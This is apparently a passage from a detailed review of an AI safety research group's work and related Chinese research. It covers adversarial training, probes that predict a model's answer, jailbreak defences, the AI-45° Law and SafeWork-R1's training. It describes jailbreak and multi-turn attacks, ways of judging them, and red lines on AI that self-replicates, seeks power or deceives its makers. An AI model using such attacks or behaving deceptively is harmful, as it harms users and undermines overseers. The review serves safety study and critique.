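Their headline result is also uncertain, because it comes from a test of only 60 prompts and is the best from a range of settings. GPT-4o judged APL's answers less harmful than the original Mistral's 83.33% of the time, against 71.67% for DPO, which is a difference of 50 wins to 43. The 95% confidence interval for APL's figure runs from about 72% to 91%. APL reached 83.33% with α = 0.2, but only 71.67% at 0.1 and 0.4. The win rate fell to 65.00% at α = 1, even though the score there is exactly the negative of the gap that DPO is meant to widen, so the attacker selects for prompts with the highest DPO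 loss. With so few prompts, some of this variation is probably chance.

### Reading an answer in advance

An operator who could tell what a model was about to write could stop a bad answer before it began. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, from February 2025, Dong and colleagues trained probes to make such predictions. A probe is a small network that reads the numbers inside a larger one. Here it reads the language model's internal state just after the prompt, before the first token of the answer, and predicts one of six things:

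| Task for the language model | What the probe predicts |
|---|---|
| Follow a general instruction | Length of the answer |
| Solve a mathematics problem | Number of reasoning steps |
| Continue a story with a new animal | Which animal it will be |
| Explain, then pick an option | Which option it will pick |
| Answer a hard multiple-choice question | Whether the answer will be right |
| Discuss a claim, then agree or disagree | Whether the verdict will match the facts |

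The main tests used models of seven or eight billion parameters from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families, each with and without instruction tuning. Predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the real ones for the tuned models, and less strongly for the untuned models. On the other four tasks, the probes beat chance for both kinds of model. The probes also worked, though less accurately, on datasets that were not used to train them, such as a different collection of mathematics problems. In further tests on models of up to 72 billion parameters, larger models were easier to predict than smaller ones from the same family.

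When Dong and colleagues asked the models themselves to estimate the length of an answer before giving it, the untuned models' estimates had almost no correlation with the actual length, and most tuned models did only slightly better. The probes did far better than either group.

For two of the tasks, the choice of animal and the correctness of an answer, the researchers also applied the probes during generation. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. Dong and colleagues take this to mean that a model begins with an overall plan, then attends to local wording, and finally returns to the plan as the context builds up. But the late rise could occur without a plan, because most of the answer has been written by then. The researchers also reused probes from the earlier experiments, so accuracy may have dipped because the model stores the same information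 differently in the middle of an answer.

Calling this "planning" goes further than the results support. Models tend to answer hard questions wrongly and broad questions at length, so a probe that had learned to recognise such questions would predict correctness and length well even if the model had decided nothing. Dong and colleagues point out that some of the information appears only in the middle or later layers, so the model must compute it, but recognising a hard question also takes computation. They leave open whether the model uses the information when it writes.

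Testing this requires changing the model's internal state and seeing whether the text changes. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) count a model as planning only if it represents a later token in advance and suppressing that representation changes both that token and the words leading up to it. By this standard, the small model Gemma-2-2B did not plan the rhyme in a couplet, although earlier research had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku did so with the same prompt. Gemma did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which Python numbers 1. Suppressing the representation of that "1" made the model close the bracket early, and the program failed.

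In *Where's the Plan?*, which cites Dong and colleagues, Ma and Rui (2026) tested more directly whether a model uses the information a probe can read from it. They trained probes to predict the rhyme of a couplet's second line from the model's state at the line break. This worked in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested. Then they replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did, because they were still relying on the last word of the first line instead of the information the probe had read at the line break.

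A rhyme is a narrower property than the length or correctness of a whole answer, so these experiments don't refute Dong and colleagues, but they do show that a successful probe is weak evidence of a plan. This matters less for a warning system, because a prediction can be useful whether or not the model relies on the information the probe uses.

### Jailbreak defence in 2026

Some recent defences use signals from inside the model in this way. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) noticed that models sometimes add a warning after writing something harmful. Their system pauses at a random fifth of the tokens and measures the probability that a lightly retrained copy of the model assigns to a disclaimer calling the text illegal and unethical. If the probability is high enough, the system stops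 the answer and refuses. On the version of Mistral-7B that Wang and colleagues used, this raised the average share of attacks blocked across seven types from 12.3% to 98.2%. A simpler defence, in which the model assesses its own finished answer, blocked 93.6%.

The method in *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) needs no retraining. It tracks how widely the model spreads its attention as it writes, compared with when it read the prompt. If attention stays unusually diffuse, the method weakens or reverses the changes that one layer makes to the model's internal state. It blocked 97.00% of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, 98.43% on Qwen2.5-7B and 89.29% on Gemma-2-9B, with false refusal rates of 1.43%, 0.60% and 6.77%. But on Qwen3-8B it raised the share of attacks blocked only from 66.71% to 68.43%. Without any defence, Llama-3.1-8B refused 7.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts. This is far below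 the 44% that Wang and colleagues report for Llama-3-8B, which is another reason to doubt that their count covers only harmless prompts.

Both methods belong to the survey's middle layer, so they protect a model only while its operator runs them. APL changes the weights, so anyone who runs those weights also gets its protection. The papers use different attacks and judges, so their percentages don't show which approach is better.

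Measured attack success rates still depend heavily on the judge. In *TeleAI-Safety*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used 19 automatic judges to score attacks on the open model Vicuna-7B. For one attack, the success rate ranged from 0% to 95%. It was 88% with GPT-4 as the judge and 56% with GPT-5.

Their benchmark also shows why high scores against a fixed list of attacks may not last. Across 14 models, all now dated, the average attack success rate ranged from 11% for Claude 3.5 to 51% for Vicuna. An automated attacker that adapts over several turns of conversation succeeded much more often than average, 40% of the time against Claude 3.5 and 88% against GPT-4.1. Dang and colleagues leave adaptive and multi-turn attacks to future work.

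## Since December 2024: the AI-45° Law and the group's place in Chinese AI safety

MODPO and the group's steering methods balance safety against helpfulness within a single model. In December 2024 Yang took up the broader question of how fast AI safety should advance compared with AI capability. Bowen Zhou, the laboratory's director, had proposed the AI-45° Law as an answer at a Shanghai conference that July. Yang and Lu developed it into a position paper, *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), with Zhou and Yingchun Wang, who works on evaluation at the laboratory.

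### The line and the ladder

On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, progress follows a 45-degree line if safety improves exactly as fast as capability. Yang and colleagues accept short-term departures from this line, but think neither safety nor capability should outpace the other for long. If safety lags, systems become more powerful than their safeguards can handle. The researchers also worry that caution will hold back useful progress if safety gets too far ahead.

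The paper adds two kinds of threshold. Red lines, which mark dangers no system should reach, come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The meetings' 2024 Beijing statement lists five: AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks power, helps people build weapons of mass destruction, carries out serious cyberattacks, or deceives its makers. Yellow lines are early warnings, and a model that crosses one needs stricter tests and safeguards.

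Yang and colleagues also sort safety research into three layers, modelled on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation", which rises from seeing patterns to acting on the world to imagining what might have been:

| Layer | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate alignment | Training the model to behave roughly as people want | RLHF |
| Intervention | Checking and correcting the system while it works | Steering an answer as the model writes it |
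| Reflection | Having the system examine its own reasoning and consider alternatives | Asking what would follow from a different action |

In addition to this ladder, they define five levels of trustworthiness: perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. A driverless car, for instance, needs trustworthy perception to notice a pedestrian and trustworthy decision-making to brake.

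The paper cites Integrated Value Guidance in the intervention layer. It lists the group's survey and MM-SafetyBench among measures that people apply after building a model, and stresses the limits of such measures. So Yang's paper places much of his group's work below the level he thinks trustworthy AI will need.

Even Integrated Value Guidance only partly fits its layer. The method intervenes while the model writes, but its scorer learns from the same kind of human judgements as RLHF, so it shares a weakness with the layer below.

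### Measuring the angle

Capability and safety have no common unit, so nobody can yet say whether a model is on the 45-degree line. A model that gains 10 points on a capability test and 10 on a safety test, both marked out of 100, has moved at 45 degrees. If the same safety test were marked out of 50, the gain would be 5 points and the angle 27 degrees, although the model would be the same. Using percentage growth doesn't solve the problem, because it depends on where the scale starts and how hard the questions are.

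Yang and colleagues call the law a guiding principle and leave empirical validation to future work. That is a fair defence of the law as a slogan against neglecting safety, which needs only a rough sense that safety work is falling behind. But nobody can yet use the law to judge whether a particular developer is doing enough.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Lu and Bowen Zhou but not Yang, tried to support it with data in *R²AI*. They plotted public benchmark scores for leading models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, found much higher scores for capability than for safety, and concluded that safety lags. But a gap between scores on two different tests partly reflects how hard each test is. Easier safety questions would shrink the gap without making any model safer.

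It also seems odd to treat falling below the line and rising above it as similar errors. Sun and colleagues warn that staying below it raises the risk of catastrophe, while rising above it "may unnecessarily stall innovation". If the first mistake could be irreversible and the second causes delay, a cautious developer should aim well above the line. The red lines avoid both problems. For example, a model that helps someone make a biological weapon has crossed a red line regardless of its average scores.

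### How the laboratory trained SafeWork-R1

In July 2025 the laboratory released a model meant to show that the law can work in practice. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes how its researchers started from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model from Alibaba that reads text and images, and trained it in four stages:

1. They taught it to reason at length, using worked examples from stronger models.
2. They used reinforcement learning to improve its general abilities, and then trained safety, values and general abilities together.
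3. They trained it to reason more briefly, because a model can spell out dangerous details in its reasoning even when its final answer is safe.
4. They trained it to search the web and to state how confident it was in its answers.

In stage 2, the researchers put the general training before the safety training because they had noticed that models tend to forget safety training when they later learn harder tasks.

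Three other models supplied much of the reward by judging safety, values and knowledge. The safety judge, trained partly on 45,000 labelled examples with images, agreed with human labels 85.69% of the time on the laboratory's own test set. A model trained to score well with this judge may learn its mistakes.

Yang was one of four "Leads", who each managed a sub-team. Above them were nine core leads, then Lu as technical lead, Shao and Yingchun Wang as co-leads, and Bowen Zhou as scientific director. Yuanfu Wang and Zhixuan Liu were core contributors, and Zhanhui Zhou and Dong were contributors.

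The list doesn't name Yang's sub-team, but it probably worked on steering, since that part of the project builds directly on his group's papers. At each step, the model generates four possible continuations. Three scorers rate them for safety, values and knowledge, and a small network weights the ratings according to the prompt. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, a continuation rated 0.9 for safety, 0.8 for values and 0.3 for knowledge scores 0.83, while one rated 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 scores 0.48. Unlike MODPO, which fixes such weights before training, this system can change them for every prompt.

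Steering raised the average safety rating on 1,000 prompts from 77.1 to 93.8, and the accuracy of factual answers from 49.2% to 54.3%. But the unsteered model wrote only one answer per prompt, and the researchers give no best-of-four score for it. Some of the gain may therefore come from having more drafts, as it did with weak-to-strong search.

### SafeWork-R1 and the law

SafeWork-R1's average on four safety tests rose from 63.4 to 89.2, and its average on five capability tests rose from 61.2 to 68.9. On MM-SafetyBench, the group's own test, its score rose from 70.4 to 92.0. Half of the safety gain came from SIUO, which pairs text and pictures that are harmless separately but dangerous together. The model also answered 99.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 91.2%, so it did not become safer simply by refusing more.

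The researchers say that these results bring the model closer to the AI-45° Law. Whether they do depends on which scores one uses. The researchers count values as part of safety in a broad sense, but test them separately, with Chinese prompts designed to draw out harmful answers and a set of moral questions about pictures:

| Model | Capability | Safety | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.2 | 81.6 | 44.7 |
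| Claude Opus 4 | 72.6 | 75.3 | 52.2 |
| SafeWork-R1 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.6 | 84.1 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (base) | 61.2 | 63.4 | 49.9 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3 | 68.7 | 55.5 |

The same experiments can support opposite conclusions about the AI-45° Law, depending on whether the safety or values scores are used. On the safety scores, every model except Gemini is above the 45-degree line, and training moved the base model further from it, from 2.2 points above to 20.3. On the values scores, every model except GPT-4o is below the line, and training moved the base model closer to it, from 11.3 points below to 4.0. Training moved the model at an angle of about 73 degrees on the safety scores and 63 degrees on the values scores.

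The results show that one training programme can raise scores for both safety and general ability. But the programme included a lot of training for general ability, so the safety training may still have limited how capable the model became. The researchers don't report results for a version without the safety training, which would help test this.

The model got worse in one area, following precise instructions, where its IFEval score fell from 86.3% to 74.9%. The researchers call this "no significant drop", which is hard to accept for a fall of 11.4 points. Including IFEval in the capability average reduces the gain from 7.7 points to 4.55.

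The jailbreak results also need caution. In multi-turn attacks, the share of harmless answers rose from 60.62% to 90.24%, ahead of 81.02% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the same safety model that supplied rewards during training also judged the answers. When the researchers read some of the conversations, they found harmful content that the safety model had not rated as very harmful.

### Successors in 2026

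Lu has led two follow-up projects at the laboratory, neither of which lists Yang as an author. The first, *Safin-1* (2026), gives cleaner evidence of how much capability a model loses when it is made safer, because it adds safety in a separate step. Its models save snapshots of their internal memory as they process text and select which ones to use for each token. The researchers then added a learned "Safety State" to this memory and left the rest of the model unchanged. They trained the Safety State on 1,000 harmful and 915 harmless requests, each with three lengths of preceding conversation.

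In the larger model, with 35 billion parameters, the Safety State cut the average attack success rate from 5.89% to 2.81%. False refusals rose from 17.6% to 19.6%, and the average on four capability tests fell from 82.07 to 78.64. A comparison model with the same training but the ordinary memory design averages 79.73 on those tests, so the safety step more than cancelled the new design's gain. The 4-billion-parameter version finished at 69.86, above its comparison model's 65.57, and also had a lower attack success rate. Safety and capability can therefore improve together, but here the capability gains came from the new design, and the safety step reduced them.

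In *ReSI*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a way to limit such losses. Their automated system attacks a model with three methods, keeps the attacks that work, and runs small experiments to see which training recipes best fix the weaknesses they expose. It then uses the most promising recipes to train candidate models in full. A candidate replaces the current model only if it is safer, still follows instructions well enough, and doesn't refuse too many harmless requests. The system repeats this until no candidate passes or it reaches a set number of rounds. It measures losses against the original model, so small declines can't add up unnoticed.

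The system never trained on X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack. The attack's average success rate across four models still fell from 86.01% to 31.45%. Its success rate was 56.69% against GPT-5.6-Luna, the best of the leading commercial models in the comparison. X-Teaming is a harder test than the fixed attacks that Wang and colleagues used for APL, because it adapts to the model's replies.

ReSI's rule is more useful to a developer than the 45-degree line because it doesn't require a common unit for safety and capability. The developer only has to check whether safety has improved and whether anything else has become too much worse. But a model could also satisfy the rule by becoming safer without becoming more capable, which isn't what the law prescribes.

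The law now also appears in work on robots and other machines. *Physical AI* (2026) adopts it as a long-term principle for systems in places such as laboratories and power plants, where mistakes are hard to undo.

### Other teams at the laboratory

Yang's group mostly develops ways to train, steer and attack models. Shao's work overlaps with this but focuses more on testing. She co-wrote SALAD-Bench, a large safety test for language models, and research on attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns. She also co-wrote *LLMs Learn to Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), which found that a small share of bad examples in the training data can make a model less honest in general.

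Yingchun Wang has mainly studied whether safety tests measure what they should. *Fake Alignment* (2023), which she wrote with Qiao and others, compared models' answers to open-ended and multiple-choice questions about the same dangers. Many models did much worse on multiple choice, which suggests they had learned what a safe answer looks like but not why it is safe.

The laboratory also tests models for the dangers that the red lines are meant to prevent. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-copying. Several departments took part, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance, carried out the biological and chemical tests. The newsletter Import AI reported that the tests covered about 20 Chinese and Western models and that the results were similar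 to those of Western laboratories.

No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the researchers couldn't rule out that most had crossed it for biological and chemical risks. This is the most practical use of the 2024 paper so far, and it doesn't involve the 45° angle. The results are now out of date. Concordia AI launched a new version of its own risk-monitoring platform in July 2026, and its newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that several models had crossed a key threshold.

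The laboratory has some influence on policy through Bowen Zhou, who chairs a new AI safety group in the national standards committee TC260, according to AI Safety in China. Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026) reports that Zhou criticised companies in the internet regulator's magazine for building models first and adding safeguards later.

### Other groups in China

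In a survey of Chinese research, Concordia AI finds that work on robustness, including jailbreaks, remains strong, and that alignment research has moved beyond improvements to RLHF. Evaluations focus more on extreme risks than they used to, while research on the inner workings of leading models is more limited. Yang's group fits this pattern fairly well. Most of its papers deal with alignment or jailbreaks, and its main contribution to research on models' inner workings is its work on predicting answers from a model's internal state.

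Yaodong Yang's team at Peking University works on the most similar topics. It made BeaverTails, the dataset used in MODPO's safety test. Like MODPO, the team's own method, Safe RLHF, separates helpfulness from harmlessness. It trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximises helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit. MODPO's weighted sum has no such limit, although a limit on average harm can still allow individual harmful answers.

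At Tsinghua University, Minlie Huang's team built SafetyBench, a set of more than 11,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English. The team has also studied a defence that tells models to put safety ahead of helpfulness when the two conflict. The defence resembles the single sentence that Liu and colleagues added to prompts in MM-SafetyBench, but the Tsinghua researchers also trained models to follow that priority. The laboratory's stronger tie to the university is through Bowen Zhou, who has a post at both.

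Xingjun Ma's team at Fudan University has a background in adversarial attacks, especially on image models. The mathematics behind APL also comes from that field. Ma co-authored *Fake Alignment* with Yang's group, and other Fudan researchers helped create SIUO, the test that accounts for half of SafeWork-R1's safety gain.

Some Chinese groups now concentrate on the extreme risks that Yang's group has mostly left to others. A group of Beijing institutes around Yi Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, presents a test for such risks in *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Concordia AI and the Tsinghua spin-off Z.AI, addresses the risks of models that anyone can download. Zhou and colleagues had raised these risks in *Emulated Disalignment*.
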